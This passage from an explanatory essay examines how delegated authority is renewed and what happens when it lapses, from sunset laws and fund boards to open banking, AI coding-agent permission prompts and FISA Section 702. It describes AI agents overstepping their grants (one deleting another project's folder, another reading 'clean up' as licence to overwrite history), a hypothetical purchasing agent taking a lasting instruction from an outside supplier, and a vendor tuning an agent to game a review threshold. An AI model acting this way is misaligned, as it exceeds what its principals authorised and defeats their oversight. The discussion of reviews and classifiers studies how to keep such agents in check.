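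Either figure is too large to take at face value. A 27 percent gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per person normally grows by about 2 percent a year, so a law requiring reviews of bodies such as cemetery boards would have more than doubled the growth rate. The Texas commission's own estimate of its savings over forty years is less than 0.1 percent of the state's economic output in a single year. Getting rid of bad rules could help the economy in ways that the state budget doesn't record, but those benefits would have to be enormous to close that gap.

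Other factors probably explain much of the difference between states. Texas, for example, adopted its law in 1977, shortly before a jump in oil prices made the state richer. Nearly every state has had a sunset law at some point, so few states that never had one remain for a long-run comparison.

The study's estimate for Tennessee is lower, at about $3,000 a person. Tennessee's administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. The institute, which employs Quandt and supports sunset laws, also gives a plausible reason why the benefits would come early: the first reviews clear out a backlog of useless agencies and rules, so later reviews find less to remove.

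Elsewhere, renewal can be close to automatic. The Idaho Freedom Foundation quotes Jason Schwartz of the Institute for Policy Integrity as writing that Idaho's rules were "more or less automatically extended under sunset review".

Israel's experience was different. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* reports that temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of the laws passed by the first Israeli parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, yet the study casts doubt on whether such laws lead to better regulation. A law can lapse simply because the event that prompted it is over, without anyone having examined whether it worked. Rates of lapse and renewal therefore don't prove whether laws were reviewed carefully or neglected.

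### Fund boards and their advisers

American investment funds have had compulsory renewals for more than eighty years. A mutual fund pools the money of many investors. An investment adviser, usually the company that set up the fund, manages the money for a fee. Investors want low fees, while the adviser's owners profit from high ones.

Section 15 of the Investment Company Act of 1940 deals with this conflict partly by making the adviser's contract expire unless it is renewed. The *Final Rule* from the SEC, the federal agency that regulates these funds, explains that shareholders must approve the contract at the start. It can then run for two years, after which the board or the shareholders must approve it at least once a year. A majority of the independent directors, who have no ties to the adviser, must also vote for each renewal. They do so at an in-person meeting called for the purpose,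 according to the Independent Directors Council's *Advisory Contract Approval*.

Mutual fund boards rarely refuse to renew an adviser's contract. In its 1966 report, *Implications of Investment Company Growth*, the SEC concluded that unaffiliated directors were generally in no position to change advisory fees. *The Mutual Fund's Section 15(c) Process* (Knickle, 2012) summarises the report's reasons: the directors relied on colleagues with ties to the adviser, had too little time, pay and information, and could not in practice dismiss the adviser or even threaten to.

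Congress responded in 1970 by requiring directors to request and evaluate the information they reasonably need, and requiring the adviser to supply it. Boards have also become more independent. The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* reports that at least three-quarters of directors are independent in more than 90 percent of fund groups, and that an adviser cannot remove independent directors.

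These changes give directors more information and less reason to fear the adviser, but they don't make the adviser much easier to replace. The adviser's staff run the fund, and many investors chose the fund because of the adviser's name. A board that refuses renewal has to find another manager for the investors' money.

Critics read the scarcity of refusals as a sign that renewal is a ritual. Knickle cites a 2003 argument in *The Economist* that boards tended to rubber-stamp their advisers' contracts. The Independent Directors Council, which speaks for fund directors, replies that annual approval draws on oversight throughout the year, and that the lowest fee isn't always best for investors. On this view, directors get what they want before the vote, and a refusal would mean that the negotiation had failed.

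If the second reading is right, the board's influence should appear in the terms it approves, and there is some evidence that it does. Spatt (2006), then the SEC's chief economist, concluded in *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors* that boards with more independent directors were more likely to approve lower fees and to merge failing funds sooner. But comparisons across large numbers of funds found little consistent link between a board's composition and its investors' fees or returns. Warner and Wu (2011), in *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?*, relate contract changes to performance and growth, among other things. A lower fee does not prove that the board bargained for it, however, because an adviser whose fund is growing may cut its fee to attract still more money.

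Lawsuits are also a poor guide to the quality of renewals. Courts rejected every challenge to directors' independence and procedures in the cases that Murphy, Liubicic and Sumiyasu (2021) reviewed, but a board can do a mediocre job and still pass the legal test. Since a 1982 appeal-court ruling that the Supreme Court endorsed in 2010, an investor has had to show that the fee is so disproportionate that honest bargaining could not have produced it.

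The rules on evidence have had a clearer effect, because the SEC can enforce them. JD Supra's *SEC Steps Into Fund Boardroom Once Again* describes a case in which the SEC charged an adviser with misleading a fund's board about the adviser's trading abilities at two meetings where the board considered the adviser's contract. The board was relying on information from the company whose contract it was renewing. Carlton Fields' *Mixed Signals* recounts that since 2001, funds have also had to publish the main factors behind each approval "in reasonable detail". This gives outsiders something to check, although a board can repeat the same paragraph every year.

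A credible threat of refusal can have the side effect of encouraging risk-taking. Many fund companies hire outside firms to manage particular funds. *Risk of Outsourcing* (2026) argues that these outside advisers take more risk when their results are close to the benchmark, the market index used as their target. A lucky bet might then save the contract. Advisers well above or well below the benchmark have much less reason to gamble. The study suggests that this extra risk helps explain why outsourced funds do worse than funds managed in-house.

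A principal should therefore avoid making renewal depend on a single pass mark. Suppose the wholesaler renewed its agent whenever the average price it paid was no more than 5 percent above market. If the average were 5.2 percent above, the agent's vendor might adjust the agent to place a large, low-priced order for tape just before the review. That would improve the average but might leave the firm with a year's supply of tape.

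### Access reviews in companies

Many companies regularly review what their employees can open and change on company computers. Software sends each manager a list of permissions, and the manager marks each one to keep or remove. An auditor may later check that every manager returned the list.

That check shows only that the managers answered. A manager who returns a list of 300 permissions after thirty minutes has spent six seconds on each, which is hardly enough to find out what a name such as "FIN-AP-RW-02" means. Managers also have an incentive to keep everything. If they remove a permission that somebody needs, that person will complain the next morning, but an unnecessary permission may cause no visible trouble for years.

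A well-designed list can help a manager make a better decision. It should describe each permission in ordinary words, give the date of its last use, and put permissions that have changed since the last review first. The manager could then spend most of the thirty minutes on the dozen that need thought. For an AI agent, the list should also include the permissions of any helper it can call on, since a harmless-looking agent may be able to pass work to one that can make payments.

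Ending permissions when managers don't respond would reverse the default, but it could also teach managers to click "keep" on every line to avoid interruptions. The company needs a way to check whether they read each line.

### How to tell whether renewal works

Imagine two companies that each review 100 grants and renew 98. The first had two unwanted grants and caught both. The second had twenty unwanted grants and caught two, so eighteen of them continue. If neither company refuses a grant that it wants, the renewal rate is

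1 − pd

where *p* is the share of grants that have become unwanted and *d*, as before, is the chance that a review catches the problem. The rate reveals only the product of the two. In the first company *p* is 2 percent and *d* is 100 percent, while in the second *p* is 20 percent and *d* is 10 percent. A good review process may even raise the renewal rate over time, if people fix problems or give up unneeded permissions before the review.

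The changes a manager makes to grants at renewal also give some evidence of how carefully they review them. If a manager has renewed fifty grants without ever narrowing one, attaching a condition or asking a question, the reviews are probably careless. But making changes doesn't prove that the reviews are careful, because a manager can make trivial ones to look careful. If two managers review similar grants and one amends a fifth of them while the other amends none, somebody should look at a few of the same files to see who is right.

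The time managers spend on a review is useful mainly for detecting the worst reviews. Nobody can examine a month of purchases in twenty seconds. But a long recorded time proves little, because the manager may have left the file open during lunch.

Problems found after renewal are more informative. Whenever the firm revokes or restricts a grant during its term, it should ask whether the evidence was already available at the last renewal. If it was, the review missed it. Recording this takes almost no effort, but the record will leave out unwanted grants that nobody discovers.

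The most direct test is to plant grants that the manager should refuse. For example, the finance department could add an agent that orders supplies for a shop the company has closed. The planted grant should carry no real authority, so that approving it does no harm. Managers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which grants are fake. Airports test their staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

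The company can estimate *d* from the planted grants and then use it to estimate *p*. Suppose managers refuse 2 percent of real grants and catch 20 percent of planted ones. If unwanted real grants are about as hard to spot as planted ones, about 10 percent of real grants are unwanted, and managers are renewing four out of five of the unwanted ones.

Small tests give only a very rough estimate of how often managers catch planted grants. If they catch two out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. If they catch twenty out of a hundred, the range narrows to about 13 to 29 percent. A large company can collect a hundred results over a year or two by testing all its managers. The planted grants should copy problems the company has had, because managers can spot an absurd fake while paying little attention. These tests do not measure how often managers refuse grants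 they should keep, so a second person should review a sample of real refusals.

The wholesaler has only one purchasing agent, so its manager would notice if a test used an invented second one. Instead, once or twice a year, the finance director could plant an error in the real agent's renewal file, such as a payment with no matching delivery, and see whether the manager asks about it before signing. The director should correct the file afterwards.

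### A renewal file for the purchasing agent

The agent's current grant expires on 30 April. An accounts clerk prepares the file on 20 April, using records that the agent cannot alter. The details below are invented.

| Question | Evidence | Finding, 21 March to 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm still need the agent? | An employee ordered by hand for one day | It took two hours, so the agent saves about ten hours a week |
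| Did it keep to its spending limit? | Card issuer's statement | 46 payments, $13,150 in total; $3,900 in the highest week |
| Did the goods arrive? | Warehouse receipts | 44 deliveries received, one on its way, one payment of $240 unexplained |
| Were the goods acceptable? | Warehouse record of returns | 2 percent returned; 4 percent in the worst week |
| Were the prices fair? | Clerk's own quotes for ten orders chosen at random | 2 percent above the best quotes on average; packing tape 15 percent above |
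| What has it promised to buy later? | Statements requested directly from suppliers | A six-month order for tape at $60 a week, $1,560 in all |
| Has the agent changed? | IT contractor's comparison with a copy saved on 1 April; ten standard test orders | One new saved instruction, to buy all tape from the same supplier; test results unchanged |
| Did last month's conditions work? | Previous renewal file | The firm set no conditions |

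*Decision:* renew for two weeks from 1 May instead of a month. Delete the saved instruction, cancel the rest of the tape order and take that supplier off the approved list. Allow no orders for delivery more than thirty days ahead. The clerk must trace the $240 payment by 27 April, or the grant will lapse on the 30th.

*Reasons:* The agent saves time and most of its purchases are sound, but it appears to have taken a lasting instruction from outside the firm, and nobody noticed for up to three weeks.

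*Prepared by* the accounts clerk, in ninety minutes. *Decided by* the purchasing manager, in thirty minutes. *Copy to* the finance director.

The six-month order would have gone unnoticed on the card statement alone, because each weekly payment was small. The price check showed that the tape was expensive, and the IT contractor's comparison showed the likely reason. The agent's own log would have listed the tape purchases as routine. The clerk can still use the log to find an order quickly, but should treat any discrepancy between it and the other records as a finding.

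The earlier calculation allowed $100 for each decision, which covers about two hours of staff time. If the file took a whole day, the manager would have good reason to want a longer term and would probably start skipping parts of the file.

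## What renewal costs the person who must renew

Time is often the smallest burden of renewal. The purchasing agent's monthly review, for example, takes far less time than the agent saves. Each request also interrupts whatever the principal is doing. If the principal overlooks it, a service they still want stops. When requests come often enough, people approve them out of habit, so renewal takes up their time without protecting them. Habitual approval is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the agent keeps working and nobody complains.

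### Ninety days in open banking

Open banking lets customers give an outside firm access to their bank accounts. For example, a budgeting app might read somebody's current account and credit card, or bookkeeping software might read a small company's accounts at three banks.

European rules that took full effect in September 2019 made this access temporary, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Customers had to prove their identity to the bank when they first connected an app, and again at least every 90 days. This check, called *strong customer authentication*, requires at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. A customer with accounts at three banks had to authenticate at all three. If they missed a bank's deadline, the app could no longer read their account there.

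If each authentication took two minutes, the customer with three banks would spend about 24 minutes a year on them. Missed renewal deadlines did far more damage. One provider reported losing over 40 percent of its customers, although almost all its customers were satisfied with the service, according to *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (2021), a consultation paper from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. A trade association put typical losses at 20 to 40 percent, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*.

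Ghela Boskovich of FDATA, a lobby group for financial-technology firms, gave a more detailed breakdown for one provider in an article for The Paypers. For every 1,000 customers, it works out roughly as follows:

| What the customer did at the 90-day mark | Customers |
|---|---|
| Authenticated on time | 269 |
| Reconnected later | 404 |
| Did not authenticate, but logged in to the app afterwards | At least 163 |
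| Did not authenticate or log in again | At most 164 |

If customers who came back still wanted the service, the deadline interrupted at least 567 wanted connections and ended at most 164 unwanted ones. The figures come from a lobby group that wanted the rule changed, and some customers may have logged in only to close their accounts. Some customers also failed to renew because the bank's system broke down during authentication. Even so, the rate of mistaken lapses was far above the 5 percent assumed for the purchasing agent.

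A lapse could also mislead customers who did not notice it, because the app kept showing old balances. One provider told the FCA that three-quarters of the businesses using its service could run short of cash as a result. The FCA also cites an estimate that open banking is worth £72 to £287 per year to each consumer, so losing it for three months would cost them £18 to £72, far more than the few minutes spent authenticating are worth.

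### What the regulators changed

The FCA's final rules, *PS21/19* (2021), kept the 90-day limit but made renewal much easier. Customers still authenticate with the bank when they first connect an app. After that, the app's provider asks them every 90 days whether they still consent, and must stop collecting their data if they do not reconfirm. Customers now pick "yes" or "no", as Finextra put it, instead of supplying two security credentials for each bank.

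The change took effect on 26 March 2022. According to Phillips-Jones, of the law firm Burges Salmon, the FCA wanted banks to adopt it widely by 30 September. It strongly encouraged them to drop the repeated authentication but did not require them to.

The FCA thought the change added little security risk, because providers already had to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate. It kept the 90-day question mainly to protect customers who stop using an app without cancelling it. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, replied that giving consent directly to the bank was safest, and that providers had to design their reminders to minimise fraud. Criminals can imitate reminders to get customers' details.

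The new arrangement also gives the provider a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the connection and now designs the screen where customers choose whether to continue it. A large "yes" button and a small "no" would probably keep more customers connected, including some who no longer want the service.

The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) reports that only three of 90 respondents opposed removing the 90-day authentication, and two thought the change did not go far enough. The FCA had no data to predict how many customers the change would retain. It expected the change to cost the industry £3.3 million up front and nothing after that.

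The European Union instead made renewal less frequent. Since July 2023, customers there have had to authenticate with their bank every 180 days rather than every 90. In the consultation before the change, *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* said that the requirement could disconnect people from services that protect their financial health. The longer term halves the number of deadlines a customer can miss but doubles how long a forgotten app can keep reading an account.

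In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule with a still longer limit. An app would have to stop collecting a customer's data after one year unless the customer renewed the authorisation. In October 2025, before any bank had to comply, a federal court in Kentucky barred enforcement of the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

### Approving an AI agent's every step

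Coding agents can ask for permission far more often than every 90 days. When a developer allows an agent to run one command, the grant expires when the command finishes. The next command needs a new grant, so a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like renewal rates, these figures do not show how carefully people read what they approved.

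Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, they saw a planted permission request that displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers withheld approval from about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but from only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

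The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful when their own files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. But a safeguard that misses most of the clearly dangerous commands from the start is poor protection, even if none of the fall comes from fatigue.

People also respond to frequent requests by turning them off, which replaces very short grants with permanent ones. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command.

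Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

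Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The interruptions are also weak evidence that users were watching for danger, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical information or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

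Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about design rather than safety, but a plan still gives the user something to decide, which a request to run another routine command usually does not.

### Consent rules that people can reuse

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, looked for an option between asking every time and never asking again. Of the 16 people in their user study, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. An ordinary "Always Allow" covers a whole tool, so if a user chooses it when an agent asks to search for prices in the sales folder, the agent can later search the user's entire home folder.

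Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that attaches consent to what the agent does with a tool:

1. When the agent tries to use a tool, ConLeash works out where the data comes from, where it will go, how sensitive it is, and what the action would change.
2. It blocks the action if the user has prohibited it. If an earlier consent rule covers the action, it goes ahead without a request.
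3. Otherwise, ConLeash offers the user a few choices of different breadth, such as allowing searches of one file or of the whole sales folder.
4. It saves the user's choice as a rule and asks again only when the agent goes beyond it.

In the user study, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. Each lasting permission was narrower with ConLeash, and earlier choices allowed 41.9 percent of the agent's actions without another request.

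Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 times the agents had gone beyond an earlier permission. An ordinary "Always Allow" would have detected none. However, Li and colleagues counted these cases using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours their program. ConLeash takes about 4.7 seconds to check an action, nearly all of it because a language model has to interpret the action. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing these interpretations in advance would remove most of the delay.

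ConLeash cannot yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so it saves the user effort by replacing many brief grants with narrower standing authority. A rule that lets an agent read the sales folder remains in force after the sales project ends. Each rule should also expire on a set date or when the project closes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests standing rules about the consequences of an agent's actions, written in plain language by people with no professional software background. Such rules may be easier to renew than a list of tools, since a manager can judge "may spend the firm's money" more easily than the name of a program.

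### Passwords that expire for no reason

Many organisations have required people to change their passwords every few months, to shut out anyone who has stolen an old one. But the change is due whether or not a theft has happened, and the user has nothing new to consider.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested how well forced password changes keep out a thief who has an old password. They studied more than 7,700 old accounts from a university that had required a new password every three months. Many people had only altered their previous password, such as by raising a number at the end. The researchers wrote a program that started from an old password and tried likely alterations.

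For 17 percent of the accounts, the program found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker who has also stolen the file of scrambled passwords can test guesses much faster. In that case, the program found 41 percent of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

The changes did stop these quick attacks on the other accounts. But a thief who steals a password early in the term has almost three months to use it, and every user has to invent and remember a new password four times a year. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against requiring routine changes, and its 2025 guidelines forbid services that follow them from doing so. A service must still force a change when it has evidence that somebody has obtained the password.

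The 90-day bank login had a similar weakness. It confirmed the customer's identity but not whether the customer still wanted the app, which was more useful to know.

### Ways to lighten the burden

| Remedy | What it saves | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask according to risk | Requests about routine actions | Dangerous actions in a low-risk class |
| Combine requests | Repeated interruptions | An unwanted grant in a long list |
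| Show only what has changed | Reading time | Slow change; an unchanged grant that nobody needs |
| Let unused grants lapse silently | Requests about forgotten grants | An unwanted agent that stays busy |
| Delegate to a colleague or a tool | The principal's attention | The delegate's mistakes and conflicts of interest |

Matching requests for approval to risk usually saves the person the most effort, because most actions are routine. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that agents should ask for consent less often, but that highly sensitive decisions should require authentication instead of a yes or no. But actions can be hard to classify correctly. In one session that Li and colleagues replayed, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project. Claude Code's automatic mode allowed the deletion because it classified it as a routine operation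 on local files.

When one request combines several renewals, the person must still answer separately for each grant, as with agents that share an expiry date. The bookkeeping customer could see three banks on one screen and tick the ones to keep, with no box ticked in advance.

A manager who sees only recent changes can miss a gradual one. If a supplier raises the price of tape by 2 percent a month, the change will look small at each renewal, but after a year the firm will be paying 27 percent more. The manager should see each current price next to last month's price and the price when the firm first approved the agent.

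Silent lapse needs a careful definition of use. Under the British rules, an app may collect a customer's data up to four times a day without being asked, so it can stay active long after the customer has stopped opening it. Use should mean the principal's use of the service, not the agent's activity. Even then, a tax program that somebody opens once a year would lose its access under a 90-day rule. Silent lapse therefore suits services that the customer can reconnect in a minute.

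### Handing approval to a tool

Claude Code's automatic mode gives most permission decisions to a *classifier*, a model that judges whether each action is safe and whether the user authorised it. Reading files doesn't need a check, and neither does editing them inside the project. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

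The classifier caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier missed. Adding a second check by the same testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, while interrupting everyone.

The classifier is less reliable when an agent oversteps while trying to help. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The tests included only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 percent.

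In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

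A tool can also learn to approve what its user would approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts people's permission decisions, and finds that people grant significantly less permission after an agent makes a mistake. Such a system might usefully tighten permissions after an error. But if it learns from approvals people gave without reading the requests, it will repeat their careless decisions.

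None of these tools assesses whether the principal still needs the agent. A classifier could approve every order the purchasing agent places even if the firm should stop using it. Another person can make that judgment. A small company might reasonably ask its accountant to review its banking connections, but the accountant should not decide whether to renew software that pays the accountant a commission.

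### Should people have to renew at all?

The evidence supports a strong case against frequent renewal, because the outcome depended heavily on how attentive people were that day. Satisfied customers lost services because they missed a renewal date, and testers who were paying little attention approved dangerous commands. A critic could argue that principals should instead limit what the agent can do, monitor it and make revocation easy, since these measures do not require anyone's attention on a schedule.

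This argument succeeds against asking a person to approve every routine action, but it is weaker against expiry itself, because people forget the grants they have made. Of every 1,000 customers in the open-banking example, up to 164 neither authenticated nor came back. Without an expiry date, the app could have kept reading their accounts for years. Britain removed the repeated bank login but kept the 90-day limit, so a regulator can cut much of the work without making access permanent.

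How often a grant expires must also depend on what else the same person has to renew. The wholesaler can manage one two-hour review a month. If it had 30 such agents, the reviews would take 60 hours a month, more than a third of one employee's working time. The firm would have to share out the work, lengthen the terms of its low-risk agents or use fewer agents.

The manager should not approve each of the purchasing agent's orders. Approving the 46 payments in the last renewal file would have taken only 46 minutes at one minute each, but nearly all were routine, and the manager would soon learn to click "yes". The card and the ordering system can enforce the limits on ordinary purchases. The firm could ask the manager to approve only single orders above $1,000, which might come up two or three times a month, and decide at the monthly review whether to keep the agent.

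## What should happen when a grant lapses

If the purchasing manager refuses to renew the agent's grant, or just forgets, the agent loses its authority while goods are still in transit and invoices are still unpaid. When the firm writes the grant, it should decide what will happen if the grant lapses, because nobody may be paying attention on the day it does.

### Six designs

| Design | What happens when the term ends | Where it works well | How people can abuse it |
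|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | All authority ends at once | Work that can safely wait | An opponent stalls until the date passes |
| Grace period | Full authority continues for a few days | Renewals that somebody overlooked | Everyone treats the end of the grace period as the real deadline |
| Holdover | Authority continues until somebody decides | Services that other people depend on | Whoever benefits delays the decision |
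| Wind-down | Work in hand continues, but nothing new starts | Deliveries, contracts, investigations | The agent starts extra work just before the date |
| Reduced authority | The agent keeps a few of its powers | Work with an essential core | The reduced powers are so generous that nobody bothers to renew |
| Named successor | Another person or program takes over | Tasks that cannot stop; absent principals | A successor who would profit from a lapse helps to cause one |

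A principal can combine these designs and choose which one applies based on why the grant lapsed. A grace period is useful when the manager meant to renew but missed the date. If the manager read the file and refused to renew, a grace period only keeps an unwanted agent at work.

The earlier figures can be used to estimate the longest grace period worth giving. A wanted grant has a 5 percent chance of lapsing by mistake, which costs the firm $2,000. If seven days of grace with daily reminders rescue four out of five of the grants that would lapse this way, the firm saves about $77 per expiry on average. But an unwanted agent costs the firm about $222 a day. Around 3.5 percent of monthly grants will have become unwanted by the expiry date, and four out of five of those would end then if there were no grace period, so the seven days cost up to $43 per expiry on average. A grace period longer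 than about twelve days would cost more than it saves.

Under the US federal Administrative Procedure Act, a business that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old one until the agency decides. This holdover protects the business from the agency's delays, but an overworked agency can leave an outdated pollution permit in force for years, so a holdover needs its own end date.

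### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A grant can safely expire when it is safe for the activity it authorizes to stop. If the purchasing agent stops, the firm orders by hand for a few days. But when the grant is itself a protection, letting it expire is dangerous because the threat continues.

Equifax, an American credit bureau, had a device that needed a valid certificate to decrypt network traffic so that security software could inspect it. According to a 2018 report by staff of the House Oversight Committee, the certificate expired 19 months before Equifax replaced it in July 2017, and in the meantime the device let traffic through uninspected. Attackers entered in May through an unpatched software flaw, spent 76 days inside, and took data on about 148 million people. Equifax's staff noticed suspicious traffic almost as soon as they installed the new certificate.

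On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in software that Ericsson supplied to mobile networks cut off service for tens of millions of customers, including those of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Engineers restored service within about a day.

The mobile outage was far more disruptive on the day, but it was short because everyone knew about it. Equifax's customers noticed nothing when the inspections stopped. If the device had blocked the traffic it couldn't inspect, the website where people disputed their credit reports would have gone offline, and somebody would probably have replaced the certificate that afternoon.

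In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for a digital-identity standards group, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that a system should normally refuse an action if it cannot confirm the agent's authority. They accept exceptions for emergency access and safety-critical systems if the designers justify each one. For example, a hospital network may have to keep carrying traffic while its inspection device is down. In that case, the lapse should at least alert someone who can fix it.

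Some grants mix powers with protections. If the purchasing agent also checks deliveries against a list of recalled products, the firm should put the checking in a separate grant with a scheduled review, so that only the authority to buy expires.

### Two American protections that lapsed

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered roughly 3,200 American sites that held dangerous chemicals. The sites had to report what they held, follow a security plan, admit federal inspectors and have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme's authority expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected when colleagues tried to pass the extension quickly, and the Senate had no time left for the slower procedure.

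The government could then no longer compel reports, inspections or watchlist checks. The sites kept their fences and cameras, and officials still offered voluntary advice. But without compulsory reports the government's list of dangerous sites gradually goes out of date, so the programme gets harder to restart the longer it is gone. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still looking for a partial substitute. GAO's *Chemical Security* recommends options for vetting staff voluntarily, and reports that 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025. Attacks on such sites are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence of how much harm the lapse has done.

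The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it about six weeks later and has since extended it only for short periods, in bills that fund the government. Because the act's expiry clause continued to protect information that companies had already shared, only new sharing lost protection during the lapse.

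Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, had not seen "too much change". But the association's members were already sharing, and Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting. A Senate bill would have applied the protection retroactively to the lapse. That would help companies that had shared information without protection, but it would not make up for warnings that other companies had withheld on their lawyers' advice.

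Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is also an obstacle to a long-term renewal of this law. Paul wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social-media companies to restrict speech. The expiry date gives Paul bargaining power over the cyber law that a permanent statute would not. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to update the law for AI.

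### Surveillance that outlasted its statute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, in a document called a certification. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June 2026 before leaving for a recess. The section expired under its sunset clause the next day.

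Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA continued after the section was repealed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the statute's transition rules, any existing order or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that order or directive. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The order is still secret, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, more than nine months after the repeal.

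These rules are unusually complete:

- Companies still have to obey existing directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.
- Companies keep their protection from lawsuits when they comply, and can still challenge a directive in court.
- The statute's limits and the court's oversight continue to apply to the surveillance.

Without the first two rules, a company might have stopped cooperating on 13 June because it thought its duty had ended or feared a lawsuit. A similar dispute arose after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008. The court held that directives issued before the expiry remained in force and that it could still compel a company to comply. The last rule matters most to the people under surveillance, since otherwise the power would have continued without its restrictions.

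But a certification approves a whole programme rather than a list of operations, so the agencies can carry on much as before instead of just finishing work in hand. The length of the extra period also depends on when the court last approved a certification, so an agency that expects trouble in the legislature could try to get a new one just before the sunset and gain almost a year. A safer clause would measure the extra period from the sunset itself, for example by ending all remaining authority 90 days later.

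After March, the agencies will generally need an order for each target, and must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. To cover that many, the agencies would have to file more than 950 applications a day, and they probably couldn't show probable cause for many of the targets.

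A lapse can also lead an agent to continue an activity under a less supervised authority. Shortly before the repeal, two Senate committee chairs asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Anyone relying on expiry to end a practice should first check whether the agent has another power to continue it.

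By late November Congress had not settled the matter. Intelligence officials were asking Congress to restore the section, and some members wanted to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-society groups opposed this, and wanted agencies to get a court order before searching the collected data for Americans' private communications.

### What the parties fall back on

Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on what permanent policy would apply if the law ended and whether certain key people can accept that policy, rather than simply on how many people like the law. In Congress, these key people include the president, the member in the middle of the House majority, and the sixtieth senator, whose vote is needed to overcome a filibuster.

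Suppose three people at the wholesaler must all agree on the agent's weekly spending limit. The manager wants $5,000, the finance director $3,000 and the head of the warehouse $2,000, and each prefers a limit closer to their own figure.

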